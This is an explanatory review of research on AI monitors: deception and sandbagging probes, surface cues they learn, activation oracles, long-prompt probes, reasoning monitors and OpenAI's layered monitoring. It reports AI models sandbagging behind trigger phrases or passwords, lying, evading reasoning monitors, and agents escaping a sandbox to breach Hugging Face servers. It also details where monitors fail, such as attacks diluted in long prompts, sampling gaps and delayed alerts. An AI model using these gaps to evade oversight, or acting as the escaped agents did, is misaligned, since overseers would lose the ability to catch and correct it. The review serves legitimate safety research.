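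With a threshold based on ordinary conversation, the probe caught 15 of the 17 examples of sandbagging (88%) at a false positive rate of 2%. On multiple-choice questions, the probe still separated the larger model's honest and sandbagged answers perfectly, but the two groups' scores were closer together than for the smaller model. The scores had also shifted, so a threshold of zero no longer separated the groups.

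In the third stage, the team trained four models to sandbag without instructions. Two learned to act as if they had received the original instructions, and two learned to copy answers from a 1-billion-parameter model. In each pair, one model sandbagged only after a trigger phrase, and the other sandbagged unless it saw a password. The probe worked well on the model trained to act as if instructed after a trigger phrase, but less well on the other three. Bloom and Cooney report that copying a weak model may teach a subtler form of deception. It may also produce wrong answers without the model deciding to be wrong, in which case the probe would have no lie to detect. This stage changed the source of the sandbagging but kept the difficulty of the questions the same.

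The Institute also used a prompted monitor to search 2,700 records of earlier tests of AI agents. The monitor flagged 12 for possible sandbagging, and human reviewers concluded that all 12 were false alarms. The same monitor had caught 84% of the deliberately created examples in a trial, but the models in that trial had been told to leave notes about how they were underperforming. A model hiding its sandbagging would leave no such notes, so the monitor could catch a much smaller share of real cases.

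## What do monitors learn instead of the intended property, and what corrects it?

The probe that caught sandbagging may have been detecting the instruction to underperform rather than the decision to do so. Many of the results so far are open to similar doubt. A monitor can do well on its training data by relying on a surface cue, a feature that correlates with the intended property in that data but isn't the property itself. In the two-feature example, probe A relied on whether an output looked right.

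Recent experiments have found four such cues: the wording of a request, the style of a reply, the situation the model is in, and the text next to the point where the monitor reads the activations. Most of the experiments varied either the cue or the property and held the other fixed, to see which one the monitor responded to.

### Wording

Developers often train a probe to detect harmful requests using a published set of harmful requests and a separate set of harmless ones. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) built probes this way for seven open models. Accuracy was always above 98% on new requests from the same two sources. They then tested the probes on three sources the probes had not seen: Dolly, which contains harmless requests, and HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain harmful ones. The table shows how often four of the probes flagged requests from each source.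 The last row is the probe that caught harmful requests most often.

| Model | Harmful training data | Harmless requests flagged (Dolly) | Harmful requests flagged (HarmBench) | Harmful requests flagged (AdvBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.4% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
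| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 16.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |

The first two probes flagged harmless requests more often than harmful ones, so a badly placed threshold is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

To find out what the probes had learned, the team first trained naive Bayes, a much simpler classifier that only counts words or short phrases, on the same data. Suppose "hack" appears 20 times as often in harmful requests as in harmless ones, and "recipe" a quarter as often. If the two kinds of request are equally common, a request containing both words has odds of 20 × ¼ = 5 to 1 of being harmful, or 83%. This classifier was 84% to 100% accurate on requests from familiar sources, usually above 95%. A classifier can therefore score highly on this data without understanding harm, although that alone doesn't prove that the probes lacked such understanding.

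In the next experiment, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each request with harmless content and kept the grammar and length the same. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o reworded them, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% as harmless. The content was harmless both times, so the wording must have made the difference.

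These two results have weaknesses. Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o to choose replacements that sounded like the originals, so "launder money" could become "lauder clothes". Some of the cleaned requests were therefore close to misspelled harmful ones. The probes also tended to pass anything unfamiliar, so they may have passed the reworded requests for being unfamiliar rather than harmless. A separate test avoids both problems by using ordinary harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these questions.

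When the team directly asked three of the models whether a request was safe, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time on every dataset. Their activations therefore probably represented the difference between harmful and harmless requests, but the probes learned the wrong feature.

The software company could easily make the same mistake. If its faulty examples come from a bug database and its sound ones from the main codebase, the monitor can learn to tell the two sources apart by their formatting or comments.

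### Asking the question before reading the activations

An ordinary probe reads activations that the model produced while doing something other than judging the monitored property. In prompted probing, developers add a question to the end of the transcript, such as "Does the passage contain violence?", and train the probe on the activations at the last token, just before the model would answer. The question should make the relevant feature more salient, so the probe is less likely to learn a different one.

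Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, tested this at OpenAI on a version of GPT-4o. The probes had to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers to obscure factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. Prompted probes did better than ordinary ones, especially when there were few labelled examples. The researchers also tested English-trained harassment and violence probes in other languages, and made a similar comparison between single messages and conversations. In all four comparisons, prompted probes matched or beat ordinary probes on new data when the two scored equally on familiar data.

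Asking GPT-4o for a yes-or-no answer, without a probe, worked well. With enough labelled examples, probes did better, and much better on the wrong factual answers. Adding the model's own answer to the probe's score did not substantially improve on the better of the two.

These tests don't show whether prompted probing corrects the fault that Wang and colleagues found, because nobody ran the bomb-and-bread test on prompted probes. Canavan and colleagues also found that probes often still followed political leaning when the prompt included a question about factual correctness, so a question doesn't always make the intended feature the most salient.

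Prompted probing also takes more compute, since the model has to process the transcript again with the question at the end. Tillman and Mossing point out a more serious risk when the monitor and the monitored model share weights. A model disposed to protect its own unsafe outputs could use the question as a cue to do so. A probe that reads only the original activations doesn't introduce this cue.

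### Writing style

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, studied Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once when the system prompt asked for honest answers and once when it asked for false ones. A probe that read the activations at the end of each answer separated the two sets with an AUROC of at least 0.998 on every model.

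Kumar then also told the models to write in one of eight styles, including pirate, robot and sarcastic. The mean AUROC fell to 0.652 on the smallest model, 0.759 and 0.609 on the next two, and 0.485 on the largest, which is no better than guessing. The suggested reason is that the probes had learned small differences in style between the honest and false answers. Larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, so those differences disappear.

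To correct this, Kumar added answers in four of the styles to the training data and tested the probe on the other four. On the unseen styles, the mean AUROC was 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the largest. Kumar concludes that narrow training data alone caused the collapse on the largest model.

The figures don't fully support this, because the second experiment also read a different layer of the largest model. These are its mean AUROCs on the same four unseen styles:

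| Layer | Styles in the training data | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | None | 0.485 |
| 34 | None | 0.921 |
| 34 | Four others | 0.983 |

Changing the layer accounts for 0.436 of the improvement and the extra styles for 0.062. The extra styles still helped, reducing the share of pairs that the probe ranked in the wrong order from about 8% to about 2%. Nearly all of that gain came from the sarcastic and Shakespearean styles, because the probe already did very well on the other two. A developer who had tested only on plain answers would have had no reason to change the layer, since layer 27 looked almost perfect on them. Having answers in several styles may therefore be at least as valuable for choosing the layer as for training the probe.

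### The situation instead of the action

Between 29% and 41% of the answers that Kumar labelled deceptive were actually correct, because the model had failed to follow the instruction to lie. The probe detected these failed lies just as well as the successful ones, with AUROCs of 0.998 and 1.000 respectively on the largest model. So the probe was probably detecting the instruction to deceive, which it could do because activations at the end of an answer also carry information from the system prompt. Kumar notes that the same result would follow if the probe detected an intention to deceive, whether or not the attempt succeeded. Which explanation is right is crucial for a company worried about an AI that lies on its own initiative, because there would then be no instruction to detect.

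Monitors that try to predict a harmful action before it happens have a similar problem. Fomin, David and LeVi report three unsuccessful attempts at such prediction in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*. In one, they gave Llama-3.1-8B the beginning of an unsafe reply and trained probes on the activations at that point. The activations revealed the prompt's subject area almost perfectly (AUROC 0.999). The best probe for the model's future behaviour had an AUROC of 0.801 and was only 5.1 points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome. Training on one subject area and testing on another gave no benefit in five of six combinations.

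In another attempt, a direction in the activations perfectly separated a fine-tuned version of a Qwen coding model from the original. But the monitor based on it flagged none of 342 cases in which the model carried on with an unsafe reply, because it had learned to tell the two models apart rather than to predict what the model would do next.

The third used directions for emotions in a scenario where Gemma-3-27B could resort to blackmail. Two versions of the scenario began with the same text, and the model's internal states were indistinguishable until the first difference. They had to match because such a model computes its activations only from the text so far, which limits how early any monitor could give a warning. Pushing the activations along an emotion direction affected the model, but the effect looked less specific to emotion after the team tried directions for unrelated subjects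 such as cats and weather.

The software company's monitor could learn something similar. If most of the known faults are in the login system, the monitor may give a high score to any change there, even a correct one, and a low score to faults elsewhere.

### Choosing which parts of the activations to use

One possible remedy is to keep the probe away from features that are specific to its training data. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* tried this with probes trained on role-play and tested on insider trading and sandbagging. It used principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, second most, and so on. The procedure was as follows:

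1. The researchers found the first 100 principal components of the role-play activations.
2. They trained a probe on role-play labels using only one component, tried each of the 100 in turn, and kept the one that gave the highest AUROC on labelled examples of the new task.
3. They added further components in the same way until none raised the AUROC by more than 0.001.
4. They tested the resulting probe on examples of the new task that they had left out of the search.

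The search ended with 8 to 15 components on average, and probes using them performed almost as well as probes trained directly on the new task. The role-play labels still determined the weight on each component, but choosing the components required labels from the new task, and a company that had those labels could simply train on them. The result is evidence that the role-play data contained enough information for a good probe, but it doesn't provide a way to find one without labels from the new task.

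The researchers also tried a method that needs no labels from the new task. For each component, they gave a language model the eight highest-scoring and eight lowest-scoring role-play examples. The model described the difference between the two groups and rated how likely that difference was to carry over to other settings. The researchers kept the 19 components that tied for the highest rating in each of two separate runs.

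| Test | All activations | 19 components, no target labels | Components chosen with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, "report" | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

Without target labels, this method achieved 78% of the improvement from the full search on insider trading but only 25% on sandbagging. Sandbagging is less like role-play than insider trading is, so the method helped less on the task where the probe most needed improvement. Both figures come from one 8-billion-parameter model and one source of training data.

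Restricting a new probe to the components that the original role-play probe relied on most did not improve transfer, which was about as poor as with all the components. We would expect this if the original probe had mainly learned features of the role-play scenarios.

### Matching the probe to the lie

Another approach is to choose the right situation for a probe to learn, on the assumption that it will learn a particular one. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* started from Apollo's recipe, in which a model reads simple facts after an instruction to be honest or deceptive. The researchers wrote new pairs of instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, concealment and white lies, and trained a probe on each. They tested the probes on ten datasets.

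Apollo's original instructions gave a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single replacement, chosen using a small validation set, gave 0.721. Choosing the best of the 16 probes separately for each dataset gave 0.797.

The gain of 0.108 is an upper limit, because the researchers chose the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results. Even if all 16 probes were equally good, the best of them on any dataset would look better than average by luck. To test this, they chose a probe using half of each dataset and compared all 16 on the other half. The chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so a good part of the advantage was real. They also generated test data for each kind of deception, so they knew the right probe in advance. That probe beat the original in 12 of 16 cases but was among the best three in only 8.

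The largest gain, from an AUROC of 0.374 to 0.697, was on a dataset where models lie under pressure. In one example, a model playing a Boeing spokesperson had to say whether the company had known about software problems before two crashes. It answered truthfully, but the original probe flagged the answer as deceptive. A probe trained on instructions to lie outright correctly scored it as honest. The researchers suggest that the original probe may treat honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

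This method is useful only to a developer who knows what kind of deception to expect. The software company could train one probe for an AI that conceals a known fault and another for an AI that exaggerates how well it has tested its code, but the company would have no probe for a kind of deception nobody had thought of. Each extra probe would also add false alarms.

### Nearby text instead of internal state

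An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. In principle, the software company could use one to check whether its AI was hiding a fault. But in about 600,000 of the roughly one million training examples for the first oracles, the task was to identify words before or after the point the activations came from. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) argue in *Current activation oracles are hard to use* that an oracle can therefore answer many questions by reconstructing the nearby text and reading it, which they call text inversion. An oracle that did this would provide no more information than a monitor that reads the transcript.

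One experiment tested whether an oracle could tell from a model's activations that a maths problem lacked a necessary fact. It used 25 problems, each in a complete version and a version with the fact missing. In the model's reasoning, 54 neutral fragments, such as "That means we only need to", appeared on both versions. The model's internal state should have differed between the two, even though the text was the same, because in one case it lacked a fact it needed. For 53 of the 54 fragments, the oracle gave the same answer on both versions, and it never identified the missing fact. This result is weaker evidence against the oracle if the activations at those fragments contained no trace of the missing fact, because then no oracle could have found it.

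In a second test, the researchers took cases where the oracle had correctly explained why a model was about to backtrack. They edited the model's earlier reasoning so that a different explanation was correct, but left the text at the probed point unchanged. Whenever the oracle updated its answer correctly, it repeated a keyword that came just before that point.

Oracles can also answer from their own knowledge. An oracle given no activations sometimes revealed more about politically censored topics than one that had them. But some of the oracles' successes did seem to depend on the activations. When the researchers nudged a model slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected it before a reader of the text could.

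Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to make text inversion less useful during training. They had a language model split reasoning traces in two and write questions about the second part. The questions had to be hard to answer from the first part's text but plausibly answerable from its activations. This raised the oracle's score from 0.244 to 0.310 on their own benchmark, where guessing scores zero. With three other changes, including the use of activations from several layers, the score reached 0.435. They describe the capability improvement as marginal, and oracles trained further on narrow tasks consistently failed to beat simple linear probes.

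They also dispute part of the criticism. On one sycophancy test, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time because it tended to answer "No" to everything, but its AUROC was 0.83, so the problem was the threshold. A bad threshold can't explain all of the earlier results, because Jakkli and colleagues also reported an AUROC of only 0.60 on their own sycophancy test, and AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. But that test had only ten prompts of each kind, so the true figure could easily be 0.2 higher or lower.

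### Four checks

These experiments suggest four checks that a monitor's developers could run on easy cases, where they have reliable labels:

1. **A bag-of-words baseline.** Train a classifier that only counts words on the same data. If it does about as well as the monitor, the monitor's high score is weak evidence that it has learned the intended property.
2. **Paraphrase.** Reword the test cases without changing whether they are good or bad, and see whether the scores change.
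3. **Matched pairs.** Compare cases that are as similar as possible except for the property itself, such as a code change with and without a login check.
4. **Held-out styles.** Leave whole styles or sources out of the training data and test on those.

Each check can miss problems that another would find. In Kumar's experiment, a word-counting classifier scored at most slightly above chance on the models' answers, so the data would have passed the first check. But the probe still relied on style and on the presence of the instructions. Reordering or rewording the answers would not have revealed its reliance on the instructions. Comparing correct answers given with and without an instruction to lie, a kind of matched pair, did reveal it.

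Matched pairs take the most work to create, but they give the clearest answer. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal wrote pairs of harmful and safe sentences to test unsupervised probes such as CCS. The software company could take 200 short, sound changes and add one fault to a copy of each. A monitor that scored at random would rate the faulty copy above the original in 100 of the 200 pairs, give or take 14. If the company's monitor did so in only 110, it probably wouldn't be detecting these faults at all, even if it had done well on ordinary test data.

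For activation oracles, the equivalent of the first check is to ask the same questions without the activations. A later version of the critique, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends this as standard practice.

Passing all four checks on short changes would still not rule out a cue that never varies among them, such as length.

### Does more varied training data help?

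Adding four styles to the training data improved Kumar's probes on styles that weren't in it. But training on more kinds of lie did not make Hopkins and colleagues' detectors any better at catching new kinds. No experiment has directly tested why the results differ, but the explanation that best fits the evidence is that varied data helps when it changes a surface cue and leaves the property the same, and helps much less when it changes the property itself.

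Each of Kumar's styles came with the same two instructions, to answer honestly or falsely. Every added style was therefore further evidence that style didn't matter, so a probe could learn to ignore even styles it had never seen. A new kind of lie, however, may have its own pattern in the model and its own surface cues. A detector can learn each kind separately, so what it learns about one may not apply to another.

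Suppose every lie has a value of 1 on a feature specific to its kind and 0.5 on a feature that all lies share, while honest replies have a value of 0 on every feature. A simple probe uses the average lie minus the average honest reply as its weights. If the training data has two kinds of lie in equal numbers, the probe gives a weight of 0.5 to each kind's own feature and to the shared feature. A familiar lie scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, while a new kind scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

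With ten kinds of lie in the training data, the weight on each kind's own feature falls to 0.1. A familiar lie now scores 0.35 and a new kind still scores 0.25, so their scores are much closer. But if lies had no shared feature, a new kind would score 0 however many kinds the probe was trained on. The detectors in Hopkins and colleagues' study transferred between similar lies, which suggests that some kinds share features and others share very little that the detectors could use.

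Other results support this. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* compared 2,000 probes trained in different ways. The choice of instructions, which determines the kind of deception, explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance, while the choice of facts in the training data explained only 2.5%. Each probe was trained on one set of facts, so the comparison doesn't directly test mixing them, but it suggests that a wider range of facts would add little. Kumar's probes also failed on other kinds of deception. On the largest model, the probe trained on factual questions had an AUROC of 0.147 on statements that contradicted the model's beliefs.

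The strongest evidence against this explanation comes from Hollinsworth and colleagues, who trained probes on data from 28 sources and found that they caught many lies of a kind almost absent from that data. But a method with no training on lies did about as well, so the variety of sources may not have contributed much. Most examples ended with a question about honesty, which may also have made the probes' inputs for different lies more similar.

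The conflict may also have other causes. Kumar's probes read activations, while Hopkins and colleagues' detectors read transcripts. Kumar's instructions to deceive were also present in every style, so the added styles may only have made the probe better at detecting those instructions. An experiment could settle the question by adding styles and kinds of lie to the same detector's training data, using lies that nobody had asked for.

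If the explanation is right, the software company should present each fault it already knows about with many different combinations of formatting, comments, authors and endorsements. It should do the same with changes that have no faults, so that none of these features predicts the label. Training on longer transcripts applies the same idea to length. Training on some kinds of fault is less likely to help the monitor catch other kinds, so the company would need examples of every kind it particularly wants to catch.

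## How do monitors hold up on long transcripts, agents and reasoning traces?

Training a monitor on long transcripts can be expensive. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built activation probes to detect requests for help with cyber attacks in users' prompts to Gemini models. Training a probe on prompts of up to a million tokens cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, because the activations no longer fitted in the chips' memory. The team therefore looked for a design that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

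### One bad token among thousands

An averaging probe can miss an attack that is surrounded by enough harmless text. Suppose a bad token contributes +20, each harmless token contributes −1, and an average above zero indicates an attack. With one bad token, a 10-token prompt averages (20 − 9)/10 = 1.1, but a 10,000-token prompt averages −0.998, almost the same as the −1 of a completely harmless prompt.

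An attention probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one and learns how much weight to give each token. If it gives the bad token 100 times the weight of a harmless one, the short prompt scores (2,000 − 9)/109, or about 18.3. But the long prompt scores (2,000 − 9,999)/10,099, or about −0.8, so the probe still misses the attack. The extra weight only increases the amount of harmless text needed to hide the bad token.

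Kramár and colleagues tried two designs that don't average over the whole prompt. MultiMax uses the highest token score, which is +20 at either length. The full version has several sets of weights and adds up the highest score from each. The other design takes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest average. With equal weights, it would give both prompts above a score of 1.1.

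To test the probes on long prompts, the team hid short harmful requests among whole code repositories, at the beginning, at the end or just before the last repository. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The harmful requests were no subtler than the usual short ones, so the experiment is close to a test of length alone. The table also shows results for "disguised" attacks, which are short requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as part of a story.

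| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Highest-scoring token (MultiMax) | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 44.8% |
| Highest-scoring run of ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% |
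| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

Scoring a prompt by its highest-scoring token nearly eliminates missed attacks in long prompts, but it raises more false alarms because a longer prompt has more tokens that could score high by chance. If one harmless token in 100,000 scores above the threshold, a harmless prompt of 10,000 tokens has about a 10% chance of containing one, and a prompt of 900,000 tokens almost certainly does. One version of MultiMax flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. Averaging over ten tokens probably helps because a single high-scoring token has less effect.

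None of this helps much with disguised attacks. The design that Kramár and colleagues chose, which uses the highest-scoring run of ten tokens, still missed 42.5% of them. It also missed 26% of attacks that unfolded over several turns of conversation, even though the training data included such conversations. The team concluded that a probe needs both a suitable design and varied training data. The design only determines how the probe combines the tokens' scores, and those scores depend on what the probe was trained on. For example, the team trained its probes on harmless questions about famous security breaches so that the probes wouldn't flag every mention of hacking.

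The 3.0% may be slightly optimistic, because the team chose this design after comparing results on the test data, including the long prompts. On short attacks alone, the design was only 1.4 points better than the attention probe, so a developer with only short test cases would have had little reason to prefer it, even though the probe missed most of the long attacks.

Developers can make their own labelled cases more easily for length than for other kinds of difficulty. The software company could put a short change with a known fault inside a very large change that is otherwise sound. This would show whether its monitor can find a short, self-contained fault in 30,000 lines, but not whether it can find a fault that arises only from how distant files interact.

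### When the evidence is spread out

McKenzie and colleagues found almost the opposite when they compared probe designs for detecting high-stakes conversations. The three best designs all combined information from every token, and designs that used the highest-scoring token or run of tokens usually did worse. This is probably because the stakes of a conversation often depend on the whole context. For example, a request for a medicine's dose could come from a student revising for an exam or a parent with a sick child, and you can't tell which from any single word.

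The right design therefore depends on whether the evidence is concentrated or spread out. A deleted login check may be visible in a few tokens, but a change that slightly loosens access rules in each of forty files has no single bad line. The software company needs to catch both, so it might need two probes.

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes entirely on synthetic conversations. GPT-4o's first drafts relied too heavily on particular words, so the team had it invent situations first and then write messages about them in different tones, lengths, languages and styles. They also removed examples that a word-counting classifier could sort too easily. They tested the probes on six other datasets, most of them from real sources, such as medical notes and discussions of mental health. The probes did about as well as monitors made from medium-sized language models.

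But the synthetic data didn't teach the probes everything they needed. After further training on examples from the new settings, they did better than a prompted model with 70 billion parameters. The synthetic data still improved the results even when there were 256 real examples to train on.

Both teams also combined probes with language models in a cascade, where the probe classifies the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a monitor that uses more compute. Google DeepMind's cascade had a lower error than either monitor alone when it passed about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the estimates are uncertain. McKenzie and colleagues saw an improvement even when the second monitor was less accurate than the probe, which suggests the two make different mistakes.

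A cascade can't correct a probe that is confidently wrong, though. The averaging probe above gave −0.998 to a long prompt containing an attack and −1 to one without. A cascade that treats −1 as clearly safe will treat −0.998 the same way, so it won't pass the prompt with the attack to the better monitor.

### Sessions that last for hours or days

An AI agent can work for a long time before anyone looks at the result, so a monitor also has to notice a problem early enough for someone to stop it. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that in March 2026, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviewed each session only after it had ended. This is fine for a ten-minute session, but an agent running overnight could do a great deal of damage before the review.

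By July, OpenAI had paused internal use of a new long-running model after a series of incidents and rebuilt its monitoring to examine an agent's whole sequence of actions. The company concluded that tests are most useful when their sessions are as long as real ones. *The Oversight Gap* supports this, since the monitors' results on short sessions didn't predict their results on long ones.

### Monitors that read the reasoning

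Monitors that read reasoning traces are usually prompted, so they have no easy training set to generalise from. They still depend on what the monitored model writes down. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) gives two requirements for a trace. It is legible if a person can follow it, and it has good coverage if it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. For example, a trace that reads "I'll fix the login page, then run the tests" is legible but has poor coverage if the model also decided to disable a security check.

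Emmons and colleagues had a language model rate traces on both requirements, after checking that its ratings fell when they made traces worse. Traces from several leading models scored well on difficult benchmarks. This is encouraging for ordinary use, but the method measures only models' default behaviour, and the team recommends separate stress tests for models that are trying to evade a monitor.

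A longer reasoning trace is generally easier to monitor than a short one, because it usually reveals more of how the model reached its answer. This is consistent with the Gemini results, where the extra text was unrelated code that gave the monitor no information about the hidden attack. A developer can make a system easier to monitor by replacing a large model that reasons briefly with an equally capable smaller one that reasons for longer, though this costs more to run.

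Models may become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it acknowledged that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring*, a Czech news report by SMARTmania. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the later GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading reasoning monitors in some tests.

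thezvi expects that reading the reasoning will soon be of little use where it matters most, but accepts that monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch some attempts at sabotage or escape. OpenAI's finding concerns only some tests, so it is too early to conclude that reasoning monitors have stopped working. It does mean that a monitor's record on one model's reasoning may overstate how well it will do on the next model's.

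### Nine hard tasks

In 2026, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues published nine tasks in which a monitor has to work out something about a model from its reasoning or conversation. They compared three kinds of probe and a word-counting classifier with GPT-5.2 prompted as a monitor, with or without a few labelled examples.

In one task, the monitor sees the first part of a reasoning trace by Qwen3-32B and predicts whether the model will stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. This is hard because the model often seems about to finish and then checks its work again. In one trace, it rechecked its work 13 times without changing its answer.

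To label each test case, the team had Qwen continue from the same point 50 times, because a model's next step is partly random. A case counted as "yes" if Qwen stopped between 20 and 60 tokens later in at least 45 of the 50 continuations, and "no" if it went on for more than 200 tokens in at least 45. They discarded all other cases. They also balanced the two labels among traces of similar length, so that a monitor couldn't succeed just by guessing that long traces were nearly over.

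The main score was the share of "yes" cases the monitor got right (the true positive rate) multiplied by the share of "no" cases it got right (the true negative rate). Random guessing scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. When GPT-5.2 had to give a plain yes or no without examples, it answered "yes" 97% of the time, although only half of the cases were "yes". It therefore got at most 3 of every 50 "no" cases right and scored at most 0.06. Adding labelled examples to the prompt made it answer "yes" every time, so it scored zero.

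The team also asked GPT-5.2 for a score from 0 to 100 and used other labelled cases to set a threshold. With no examples in the prompt, the monitor answered "yes" to 76% of the test cases, all maths puzzles, when the threshold was set on other maths puzzles, and to 93% when it was set on chemistry questions. Prompted monitors therefore don't entirely avoid the problem that trained ones have, since this one was not trained for the task but still got worse when its threshold came from a different kind of case.

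The probes did much better on this task. Each had an AUROC above 0.90, even after training on a mixture of subjects other than mathematics. One kind of probe and the word-counting classifier did better after this training than after training on maths puzzles, perhaps because the mixture was more varied.

The best probe or word-counting classifier beat the best prompted monitor on six of the nine tasks. The team deliberately looked for tasks on which GPT-5.2 did badly, so this doesn't show that probes are better in general. They also tried only one model, at medium reasoning effort, and don't claim to have found the best prompt. On a task about the model's response to a follow-up, the prompted monitors did better on out-of-distribution cases. On another, which was to spot reasoning that would lead to an unusual answer, most methods were close to guessing.

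The success of the word-counting classifier is harder to interpret. The classifier reads the same text as GPT-5.2, so the text contained useful evidence that GPT-5.2 missed. But the classifier can't follow an argument, so it must have relied on words that tend to appear with each label. Those associations carried over between subjects in these tests, but they might not carry over to a model that writes differently.

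Ivanova and colleagues changed the subject of the cases but not their difficulty, and kept only cases with a nearly certain answer. The tasks also mostly involve predicting ordinary behaviour rather than catching misconduct. The results give the software company a good reason to try a cheap probe alongside a prompted monitor, and to check how often the prompted one simply gives the same answer.

### Several monitors in layers

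OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes how the company combines several kinds of monitor to watch its own most capable models. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes the four layers:

1. Activation probes look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI has set them to miss as little as possible, even if this causes more false alarms.
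2. A language model reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools.
3. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. It can read the rest of the agent's history and run code in an isolated environment.
4. For sensitive work, a further check compares the transcript with network logs and other outside records before deciding whether to alert a person.

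This makes long histories practical to monitor, because the most expensive monitors examine them only when a cheaper one has flagged something. However, a mistake in an early layer can keep a case from reaching the later ones. OpenAI therefore also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag. The company is still testing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, according to Diario TI's Spanish-language report *OpenAI*.

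The random sample can help estimate how much the probes miss, but it is unlikely to catch any particular missed episode, which has only a one-in-twenty chance of reaching the reviewer. The reviewer must then recognise it. For its most important training runs and its internal coding agents, OpenAI sends activity straight to the reviewer instead of relying on the probes. In these cases, the reviewer checks the agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to save space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

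The network logs in the fourth layer can make a hard case easier to judge. If an agent connects to the internet from an environment that is supposed to be isolated, the logs may show it even if nobody can follow the agent's code. The software company could also use logs to catch an AI that opens files it has no reason to open. But logs recorded while the AI wrote the 30,000-line change may contain no sign of a fault that takes effect only when customers use the software.

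False alarms limit how OpenAI can use the alerts. According to Diario TI, only alerts about the most advanced training runs can wake someone at night. Most other alerts reach people only during working hours. OpenAI has switched off these urgent notifications for internal coding agents. A monitor can therefore detect a problem hours before anyone acts on it. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause an agent if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

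OpenAI also compared models in the reviewer's role. GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than GPT-5.6 Terra or GPT-5.6 Luna, but OpenAI acknowledged that part of the advantage came from tuning the prompt for Sol. The company didn't publish detection rates, so outsiders can't tell how large the difference was.

A model may also adapt to its monitor, so OpenAI doesn't reduce a model's training reward when a monitor flags its behaviour.

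### What a replay can prove

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not switched on its misbehaviour monitors for those tests. It later expanded its monitoring system and replayed the recorded behaviour with the new monitors running. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems.

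The replay is good evidence that the new system can recognise this incident, and that the alert would have left plenty of time to respond. It is much weaker evidence that the system would recognise other incidents. OpenAI knew what had happened when it improved the monitors, so the replay resembles testing a model on its own training data. The company also ran the replay itself, and as Diario TI notes, nobody has published an independent check. Outside researchers had tested OpenAI's monitoring that summer, but they assessed the version from before the expansion.

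Even if OpenAI had never seen the incident before, one success would reveal little about the detection rate. A monitor that catches half of such incidents would still pass a one-incident test half the time. A monitor that flags everything would always pass, so interpreting a replay also requires knowing the number of false alarms on ordinary work.

A replay also can't show how the agents would have responded to an intervention. If OpenAI's staff had intervened after 30 minutes, the agents might have stopped, or they might have tried something else that the monitors would have missed. Replays can also only include incidents that someone has recognised. The July incident was an easy case in this respect, because once people had the records, they could see that the agents had done something wrong.

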